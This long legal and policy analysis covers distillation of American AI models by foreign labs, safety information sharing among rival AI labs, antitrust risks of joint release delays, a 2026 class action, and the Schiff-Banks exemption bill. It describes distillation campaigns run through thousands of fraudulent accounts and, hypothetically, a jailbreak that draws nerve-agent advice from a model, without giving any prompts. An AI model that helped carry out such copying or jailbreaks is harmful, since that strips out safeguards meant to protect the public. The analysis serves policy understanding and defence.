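The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match over a few months. DeepSeek, the company OpenAI singled out, made less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, while MiniMax made about four-fifths. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A warning that takes a week to clear a rival's legal department would arrive too late to stop such a switch.

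The companies supplied all these figures themselves, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind them. The figures also measure different things, since Google described one campaign and Anthropic added up three. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) treats Google's report with some suspicion, as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero.

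### Were the labs working together?

In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) presented the three labs' use of the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation as a rare collaboration between rivals. But in June, Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee that antitrust law had forced the Forum to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said its members had not discussed how to counter it (transcript: Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

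The two accounts are compatible on the main point. Bloomberg reported that the companies shared information to detect copying, and Meserole's answer implies that members did talk about detection, however carefully. Business Today went further when it retold the story in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026), writing that the companies were sharing information to "spot and block" copying. That is harder to reconcile with Meserole's answer, unless each company did its own blocking.

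Some sharing may also have taken place outside the Forum. Meserole said he could speak only for his own organization, and Anthropic had announced in February that it was giving technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. Such outside sharing could explain why the collaboration sounded more active in April than in June. But Bloomberg's sources described sharing through the Forum, so the two accounts still differ over how much the labs shared there. Neither says how many indicators the labs exchanged or whether they led to any bans.

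In the invented example, each lab could decide for itself to close its 40 accounts once the pooled records revealed all 120, so the labs wouldn't need to discuss countermeasures. Joint discussion matters more for defences that work only if everyone adopts them. If two labs hide their models' reasoning and a third doesn't, the copier can go to the third. If one lab limits a new model to trusted customers but a rival puts a similar model on general sale, the copier can distill the rival's. A court might treat an agreement to limit releases as a restriction of output, so the Forum's members had reason to avoid the subject. In his written testimony, Meserole said that clearer guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

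### Safety or revenue?

The Forum's contract allows sharing only for safety and security, so it matters whether copying a model is a safety problem. Meserole argues that it is, because the student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student for anyone to download, as Chinese labs often do, criminals can use those abilities too. Just Security explains that a company running a closed model can monitor its users and block dangerous requests, but can't do this for copies on other people's computers. Even if the developer trained a downloadable model to refuse such requests, someone can cheaply train the refusals away.

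But the labs also have a financial interest. US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to the Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. Google (2026) calls it "a type of corporate espionage". Google Threat Intelligence Group also writes that the practice does not typically put average users at risk and mainly endangers the companies that develop and sell models. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, which its customers pay for. Anthropic did not report that the copiers had asked for help with weapons.

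Even so, a commercially valuable skill can also be dangerous. A model that is very good at writing and checking code is likely to be better at finding flaws to attack. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned in an April memo both of cheap copies undermining the American market and of copiers deliberately stripping out security measures.

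The safety argument is strong for some cases and very weak for others. Google gives the example of a competitor that copies a model built to analyze financial data. That may be unfair to the developer, but it is hard to see how it endangers the public. The labs could reasonably limit a safety exchange to campaigns that target abilities that could cause serious harm. That limit would be hard to apply, because a proxy service may serve both kinds of copier from the same accounts, and a campaign to copy general reasoning could help with almost anything.

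The safety argument has another problem. A downloadable model built without copying is just as dangerous as a distilled one that has the same skills and lacks the same safeguards. Distillation changes only how soon such a model appears.

Labs also have less reason to keep quiet about copying than about dangers in their own models, because a lab that reports a copier is the injured party. That may be why three companies came forward within two weeks. Toner told the Senate that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She argues that safety test results, for example, overlap very little with the trade secrets a copier would want.

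### How much of the American lead has gone

At the June hearing, Meserole estimated that foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match leading American ones, but now took "four to six months, something like that". This was a spoken answer to a question, and he gave no source for either figure.

Other estimates support the second figure better than the first. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models (those anyone can download) trailed closed ones in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. This estimate covers only one field and compares types of model rather than countries, but Chinese labs produce many of the best open-weight models. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the same hearing that open models were only "a couple months behind".

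The lead may have been well under 12 months for some time. Fist told another House committee in April 2025 that DeepSeek's most impressive advances were about eight months behind the best American models. If he was right, the lead has since shrunk by perhaps two to four months, rather than the six to fourteen that Meserole's figures imply. Meserole didn't say when the lead was 12 to 18 months, so he may have meant an earlier period.

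It is also unclear how much of the change is due to distillation. Meserole said only that he didn't think the shrinking lead and the growth of distillation were unrelated. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has an interest in this explanation because the company supports controls on selling advanced chips to China, and Chinese progress otherwise looks like evidence that the controls have failed. Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks distillation helps but is probably not the main cause. She points to Chinese engineers' own innovations, and to hacking and theft by insiders.

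Toner's view fits the public evidence better. The labs have counted the copiers' questions, but those counts don't measure how much the answers improved the copiers' models. If distillation accounts for even a month or two of the lost lead, slowing it would give defenders that much longer to repair their software before a comparable model becomes free to download, though it would not restore a lead of 12 to 18 months.

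## What competition law allows now

The Frontier Model Forum was cautious even about discussing how to spot model copying because it feared antitrust law. That fear comes mainly from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that two or more companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. A lab that acts alone can't break Section 1, even if it holds back a model for a year.

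The Justice Department can bring criminal charges for the most obvious violations, such as price-fixing. It can also bring civil cases, as can the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and injured customers. Customers who win collect three times their losses. A lab's legal risk depends on what it shares, but more on what it agrees to do afterwards.

### Sending a rival a technical flaw

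Suppose OpenAI finds a jailbreak that works on Google's model as well as its own, and sends Google the prompts. Google learns nothing about OpenAI's prices, customers or plans, and each company still decides for itself how to respond. Customers get a safer product. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition. A legal analysis published by Mondaq compares reports of model vulnerabilities and malicious uses to the cybersecurity sharing that the agencies already accept.

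The labs could still violate competition law by agreeing on a response. If they agree to charge extra for a protected version, they have fixed a price. If they promise each other to close a suspected copier's accounts, they have organized a group boycott, and courts have held some boycotts illegal per se. Labs that pool evidence about a copier should therefore each decide alone whether to ban anyone.

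Excluding a competitor from the exchange can also create legal risk. Courts rarely make a single company help its rivals, but they are more suspicious of a group of companies that controls something its rivals need. If business customers began to insist on models whose developers receive the Forum's warnings, an excluded developer such as Cohere or Mistral would have a serious complaint. Clear and neutral admission rules would reduce that risk.

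### Exchanging results from unreleased models

Test results from unreleased models are riskier to share, because a competitor can learn from them what is coming. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what price they had last quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed on a price, but the Supreme Court found the exchange unlawful because it tended to stabilize prices in a market that a few sellers dominated. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court explained that exchanging price information is not per se illegal, since it can make a market work better. The Court said judges should look at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

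Both factors count against the labs. Few companies build the most capable models, and results from an unreleased model are recent, specific and secret. Labs compete largely on what their models can do, so these results matter even though they aren't prices. Suppose Lab B's next model solves 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and B learns that Lab A's solves only 40 percent. B then knows it is ahead and can postpone its launch or spend less on improvements. Either would harm customers, even though neither lab promised anything.

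The exchange also has a safety benefit, because each lab learns which skills to test for before release. A court would weigh this against the harm and ask whether the labs could have got the same benefit by sharing less. Often they could, for example if Lab A reported only that an unreleased model had crossed an agreed danger threshold and left out the score, the model's name and its launch date. An outside body could collect the scores and publish only a common test. Lab A's rivals might still guess whose model it was, but they would learn much less about how far ahead or behind they were.

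*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in their 2025 exercise. This is a guess, and the companies had other reasons to protect unreleased work. But a lawyer could have approved tests of released models much more easily than tests of unreleased ones.

### Agreeing to delay a release

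Courts ordinarily treat an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as illegal per se, because it restricts output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this rule to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who then stop work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to the scheme.

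| Arrangement | What each lab commits to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; it decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | It promises the auditor that it will pause when the auditor's tests require it | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still holds back another's product |
| Formal agreement between labs | It promises its rivals that it will pause | High, because a court could condemn the agreement per se |
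| Pause required by statute | It obeys the law | Low, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy |

A pause works best if the labs write down their promises, notify each other of failed tests, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an agreement.

Labs can also create evidence of an agreement by accident. Suppose Anthropic warns OpenAI and Google about a dangerous capability, and all three then delay their next models. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour alone does not show a conspiracy, and each lab may have had the same good reason to wait. But if their safety teams also discussed launch dates when they shared the warning, a plaintiff could argue that the labs had agreed to wait together.

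Courts might treat a short delay more leniently if it serves a joint project. For example, two labs could test each other's unreleased models and agree that neither will launch until the tests finish in two weeks. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it even to limits on televised college football, because competing teams have to agree on some things to have a league at all, but it still struck the limits down. The labs could reasonably argue that their joint testing needs a two-week delay, but that argument would be very weak for an open-ended pause.

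### Safety arguments in court

The labs would want to argue that a delay prevents a disaster, but American courts have given such defences little weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association banned its members from competing on price and argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not use the rule of reason to argue that competition was bad for their industry.

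The Court rejected a similar argument in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers might deny patients necessary treatment on the basis of X-rays alone. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants refused new cases until the District of Columbia raised their pay. The Court accepted that higher pay might improve the defendants' representation, but it held the boycott illegal per se.

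Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The labs would therefore have to persuade a court that a much larger danger calls for a different rule, and they can't count on succeeding.

The engineers' case is a smaller obstacle to sharing than to delay. A lab that warns a rival about a jailbreak can argue that the warning makes both products better, a benefit that courts count, without claiming that competition is dangerous. Courts accept many private safety standards for similar reasons, but they watch for abuse. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the country's largest maker of steel conduit had packed a meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The Supreme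 Court refused to shield the company from antitrust liability.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They say slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

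The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for companies to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed it the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs cite a July statement by senior staff at several labs, who wrote that competition was too strong for any company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

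The July statement could help either side. It gives the labs a motive to agree, but its signatories asked governments to act, and antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. The public endorsements are also vague. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but his specific promise was to give independent evaluators more access. To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies actually made an agreement and that it caused their losses.

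Even a weak case can worry the defendants. If a jury found that the alleged agreement had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month for six months, their losses would be $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. A plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, and federal antitrust law gives that company no right to make the others pay their share.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the group case and send its customers' claims to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs had asked the judge to refuse. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had denied the company's request to separate itself from the case. This procedural ruling did not settle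 whether the companies had made an agreement or broken the law.

The case is about the pace of development rather than warnings about flaws. But the plaintiffs could demand records of the companies' safety discussions to look for an agreement, which gives lawyers another reason to keep those discussions narrow.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Competitors in other industries already share warnings about cyberattacks. In 2000 the Justice Department approved a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, an energy research organization, to exchange information about security threats among energy companies. The plan ruled out discussion of prices, purchasing or future product innovation. In April 2014 the Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that extended the same reasoning to other industries. The agencies expected properly designed sharing of technical threat information to raise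 few antitrust concerns, as long as companies did not share information such as prices, output and strategic plans.

AI labs can easily follow these rules when they share jailbreaks. Capability findings are harder to share within the rules, because a dangerous new skill is often also a future product innovation. The 2014 statement describes only how the agencies intend to enforce the law, so customers and states can still sue.

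Congress went further with the 2015 cyber-sharing law, under which companies do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes. This exemption binds courts and private plaintiffs as well as the agencies. It does not cover price-fixing or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law also limits lawsuits over sharing, FOIA disclosure and regulators' use of the information. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* adds that a company can share without giving up legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court.

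The 2015 law was not written for AI, and how well it fits depends on the threat. If hackers try to steal a model from a lab's computers, their methods are clearly cyber threat indicators. Labs could also reasonably claim protection for sharing a jailbreak that gets a model to write attack software. But a jailbreak that draws out advice on biological weapons may not threaten any computer system. It is also doubtful that the law covers distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Someone who distills a model through thousands of fraudulent accounts does more than that, but a lab would have to argue that the law covers it. Felstead sees some merit in applying the law to AI safety research, but recommends an express exemption because it is uncertain whether the law applies.

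The law has also become unreliable. Congress passed it for ten years, then let it expire during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) lists two lapses, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The February renewal ran to 30 September, and a stopgap funding bill then extended the law to 11 December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that companies can't easily make long-term plans around a law that Congress keeps renewing for a few months at a time.

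The House has passed a ten-year extension as part of its annual defence bill. MeriTalk reports that the provision would also add a definition of AI and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. The Senate has not agreed to the extension. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post.

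By 3 December Congress had still not extended the exemption. That day the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a vote on a large bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that Thune was still negotiating the text. All three earlier extensions came with funding bills, so this one might include a fourth. Without another extension, the exemption will not cover anything companies share after 11 December, although it will still protect what they shared while the law was in force.

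It isn't clear how much another lapse would hurt. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share information, told Roll Call he had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. Both lapses also fell within the Forum's first year of sharing. But 35 business associations argue that fast sharing depends on legal certainty, and a company that hesitates to share a warning may leave no public sign of it. Established groups can probably cope with a lapse of a few days or weeks better than new ones, because they already have contracts and habits to rely on.

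### Guidance and its limits

Labs have less general guidance than they did a few years ago. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the law. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for joint projects that the agencies would not ordinarily challenge. The main one covered projects whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of the market, so it would probably not have helped the Forum's six members. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies would judge projects above that limit.

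By June 2026 the Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI labs. Useful guidelines would specify, for example, whether labs may exchange results from unreleased models if only safety staff see them, and how an outside body should handle those results. The agencies could also say when they would judge a delay under the rule of reason.

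A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the Department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A letter would suit a stable arrangement such as the Forum's contract, but not an urgent warning. The Department reviews only plans that companies have not yet carried out, and it normally publishes the request and its answer. It can later change its position, and its letter doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, although a court may find it persuasive.

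The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection for joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses if the participants have notified the agencies. In the invented lawsuit above, this would reduce the damages from $180 million to $60 million. Joint safety tests could qualify, because the Act covers experiments and the exchange of research information. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, and it does not protect exchanges of prices or marketing plans that the research doesn't reasonably require. A 2004 amendment extended similar benefits to organizations that write standards, but not to the companies that participate in those organizations.

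### Do the labs need more protection?

Anthropic has asked for clearer antitrust rules, and Amodei's essay called for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Felstead argues that legal uncertainty deters cooperation, and the best public evidence for this is Meserole's account of how carefully the Forum approached distillation. But labs have shared jailbreaks and tested each other's models without an exemption written for AI, so the uncertainty seems to limit what they discuss more than it stops them from talking.

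Current and former officials from both parties doubt the labs need special treatment. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws apply to companies that sell dangerous products.

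OpenAI has also played down the need for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the labs' September talks did not require one, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. They may well be right about those talks, if the companies kept to safety standards. But OpenAI had good reason to sound confident, because saying it needed a waiver would raise doubts about whether its current talks were legal.

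The labs and the officials are often talking about different acts. Kanter's answer fits a warning about a jailbreak, but a joint slowdown is much closer to the conduct that antitrust law exists to prevent. Officials' reassurances also can't stop a customer from suing, so the labs would still have to answer the September lawsuit even if Woodward decided not to prosecute them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes antitrust experts anonymously. Most of them opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that the engineers' case arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition. If that is correct, guidance could reassure labs about exchanges that do little harm to competition, but it could not protect an agreement to delay a release.

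Guidance therefore seems the right remedy for exchanges about unreleased models, because the legality of those exchanges depends on details that the agencies could spell out. Ferguson might support it, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. An enforceable joint delay would need a statute that either requires it or exempts it from competition law. The Schiff-Banks bill, introduced in July 2026, would exempt some AI security cooperation.

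### The European rules

Labs that sell in the European Union must also follow Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) that have the object or effect of restricting competition. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that competitors could break this rule by exchanging sensitive information at a single meeting.

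The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an exchange of information as especially serious if it reduces uncertainty about what rivals will do next. Details of a technical flaw do not normally do this, but a launch date does, and detailed results from an unreleased model might. Under the guidelines, a company can be liable even if it only receives such information. If a rival's engineer adds a launch date to a jailbreak report, the recipient should reply that it doesn't want such information and keep a record of the reply. The Commission accepts the use of "clean teams", staff who handle sensitive material and stay out of daily business decisions. This arrangement resembles the separation that the labs' contracts should already require.

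European law leaves more room to justify a restriction. Companies can defend any agreement under Article 101(3), at least in principle, if they prove four things:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- the restriction is indispensable to that benefit;
- enough competition remains.

EU law lets companies try to justify even the most serious restrictions on competition, a defence American law rules out once a court has classed an agreement as illegal per se. Companies rarely succeed, however, and labs would find it hard to prove that a joint delay was indispensable if each could have delayed its own model. EU courts also sometimes permit restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, but in *European Superleague* (2023) the Court of Justice refused to extend this to agreements whose object is to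 restrict competition.

Labs could agree on a common test for dangerous capabilities, but they should not agree to make their models no safer than the test requires. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler in a similar way over car emissions. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had discussed the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted some of their other technical cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

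Private lawsuits are less of a threat in Europe than in the United States, where successful claimants can recover three times their losses. But the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and an American exemption would not protect a lab from that fine.

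## The Schiff-Banks bill, clause by clause

Agreeing to delay a release carries more risk under US antitrust law than anything else labs might do together. A bill in Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would make it legal, on certain conditions, for companies to agree to hold back AI because of certain dangers. It would also let them exchange information about those dangers without violating antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House the same day.

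The sponsors promote the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese labs that copy American models. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, begins with distillation. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes sharing threat information and coordinating "defensive measures" but doesn't mention joint delays. This is a large omission because the delay clause would change the law far more than the rest of the bill.

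### The six covered risks

The exemption applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The bill defines this as the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or of an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, through theft, distillation or other means that pose a significant threat to national security;
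- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, with a significant effect on security or on public health or safety;
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down the AI;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above;
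- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of those harms, or that benefits one of the four countries or an entity it controls.

The word "potential" means labs don't have to wait for harm. A lab that suspects its model can help someone design a pathogen could ask a rival to check. But the list leaves out many ordinary abuses. A jailbreak that makes a model write convincing scam emails would normally fall outside it, and labs that shared one would have to rely on existing law.

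The list covers model copying less clearly than the sponsors' publicity suggests. The first item covers a copier only if one of the four governments owns, controls or directs it. Anthropic traced its copiers to Chinese companies, and a lab might struggle to prove that the Chinese state directed them. The last item is easier to use because it defines unauthorized access to include systematic querying meant to copy a model's abilities. It can apply to a copier with no government ties if the copying creates a substantial risk of, for example, help with a weapon.

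### The two protected acts

The first clause of the exemption lets "2 or more non-Federal entities" exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without first notifying the government. The bill uses the 2015 cyber-sharing law's definition of these entities, which covers private individuals and organizations of any size. A startup or an independent researcher would qualify just as Google would. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one lab could lend another a team of testers.

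The delay clause lets companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before the delay starts, they must send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The companies don't need the Department's approval and don't have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and doesn't require an outside expert to confirm the danger. In principle, three labs could send a letter and then stop training their next models for a year, although they might later have to justify the decision in court.

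Representative George Whitesides's office says in *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* that the exemption is meant to cover agreements made through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and CAISI, though the bill names neither. CAISI is a federal agency, so it isn't itself a "non-Federal entity", but labs that cooperate through it would be.

### Conditions and limits

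Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, but the bill's definition of that phrase allows other purposes that make up no more than "an insubstantial part of the relevant action". Without this allowance the exemption would be nearly useless, since a company always has some commercial interest in making its product safer. The bill doesn't specify how to measure an insubstantial part, so courts would have to decide.

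A company that receives information must also use it for a security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. These controls could include the separation between safety and product staff that a good sharing contract already requires. A recipient that fails either requirement loses its exemption, but the sender apparently keeps its own. That is fair, because a lab that sends a warning can't supervise what a rival does with it.

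If someone sues, the companies have to prove it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the bill allows. That protects customers, but it also means the exemption would seldom end a lawsuit quickly. A judge usually can't decide what a company's purpose was until the other side has seen its emails, and by then the company has spent a lot on lawyers.

The exchange clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. In the bill's text, these limits apply only to exchanges of information and assistance, though Banks's office presents them as prohibitions that cover the whole bill. The main protection against abuse of a joint delay is the exclusive-purpose test.

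The list leaves out the 2015 law's exclusions for customer lists and future competitive plans. The drafters may have dropped the exclusion for customer lists so that labs could compare the accounts that copiers use. They may have dropped the one for future plans because labs can hardly discuss an unreleased model without revealing some of their plans.

The mention of boycotts creates a problem for the bill's advertised use. If three labs agreed to close a copier's accounts, a plaintiff could still call that a boycott, which the exchange clause doesn't permit. The delay clause might protect the labs better, since closing accounts arguably limits the "use" of AI, but they would have to notify the Department first.

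The bill exempts delay notices from FOIA disclosure and gives the Department no discretion to release them. It also lets the Department use a notice "solely" for the section on injunctions. Read literally, this would stop the antitrust division from telling CAISI that three new models can help make a nerve agent, unless it needed CAISI's advice on whether to go to court. Congress seems to have little reason to want that restriction.

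Finally, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. Companies can't rely on the exemption in such a case if they fail to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. That could happen if three careful labs held back their models while a fourth, with weaker safeguards, launched a similar one and took their customers. The court could then end the delay, but the labs would not owe damages merely because it had increased the risks.

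### Three test cases

**A researcher emails a jailbreak.** A safety researcher at Lab A finds a series of prompts that gets Lab B's model to explain how to make a nerve agent. She emails the prompts to Lab B's safety team, which uses them to fix its filters.

The exchange clause is meant for cases like this. Help with a chemical weapon is a covered risk, the researcher wants to prevent it, and the bill doesn't require her to get anyone's permission. Lab B also qualifies if it restricts the prompts to staff who work on safeguards.

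Two small doubts remain. First, the prompts might produce only vague or mistaken advice, which wouldn't "substantially facilitate" a weapon. But the bill covers identifying and evaluating a potential risk, so a court should accept an honest mistake. Second, Lab B might have had no internal controls when the email arrived. The bill doesn't specify whether the lab could add them afterwards, so every lab that might receive such an email should set them up in advance. Neither doubt matters much, because the email would almost certainly be lawful without the bill.

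**Three labs hold their models for 60 days.** Labs A, B and C each have a model that can find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. A and B are ready to launch on 1 March, but C needs until 20 April to finish. The three notify the Department, then agree not to release their models before 30 April, so that software companies have time to repair the worst flaws.

Under present law, a court could condemn this agreement without considering its benefits. The labs would have a good defence under the bill, because an offensive cyber weapon is a covered risk, the labs gave notice, and defenders can make good use of the delay.

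C's purpose is easier to challenge, though. A and B lose 60 days of sales under the agreement, while C loses only 10, and the agreement stops both rivals from getting a 50-day head start. A plaintiff would argue that C joined to prevent that head start. Because each company has to prove its own purpose, A and B might keep the exemption while C lost it. The bill doesn't explain what would then happen to an agreement in which only some parties were exempt.

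If the labs extended the hold to 90 days, they would be wise to send a new notice, since the first one described a shorter hold. The bill doesn't clearly require this. It also doesn't clearly protect talks that fail before the labs send any notice. The labs could try to defend such talks as an exchange of information about a risk, but any discussion of release plans would open the purpose of the talks to dispute.

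**The same labs swap launch dates and prices.** During the 60 days, sales managers at the three labs tell one another when they will launch after 30 April and what they will charge.

The prices are not protected, because the exchange clause excludes them by name and they have nothing to do with giving software companies time to fix flaws.

Launch dates are harder to judge than prices, which the bill excludes by name. The labs can't agree to wait until 30 April without telling each other that they won't launch earlier, so that assurance is part of the delay. An exact launch date in May isn't, because it helps each company plan its marketing around the others. However, the bill doesn't exclude launch dates by name, so the labs could try to argue that they needed to share exact dates to avoid a rush of releases on 1 May. They would need very good evidence that such a rush was a security concern.

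The managers' conversation might also endanger the exemption for the 60-day agreement. A court could treat the delay and the exchange of prices as separate acts and protect only the delay. Or it could treat them as parts of one "relevant action", find that a substantial part of it was commercial, and withdraw the exemption from all of it. Because the outcome is uncertain, the labs should keep their sales managers out of talks about the delay.

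### What the bill leaves to other laws

The bill exempts companies only from antitrust law. The researcher at Lab A could still break her employment contract by emailing the prompts without permission, and her employer could still lose its trade-secret rights through a careless disclosure. Labs that compared customers' account records would still have to obey privacy law. The bill also leaves out the 2015 law's protections against some lawsuits and against the loss of legal privilege, although Whitesides's office describes the bill as tracking that law.

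The labs would therefore still need a contract like the Forum's. A secret delay notice also might not stay secret, because the bill does not clearly stop someone who sues a lab from demanding the lab's own copy.

The bill's exemption may also not cover stricter state antitrust laws. It applies to state laws only so far as they are consistent with federal law, which the bill defines as "to the extent they do not conflict". A state attorney general might argue that a stricter law conflicts with federal law, so the exemption doesn't apply to it. The labs would reply that federal law should prevail, and a court would have to decide.

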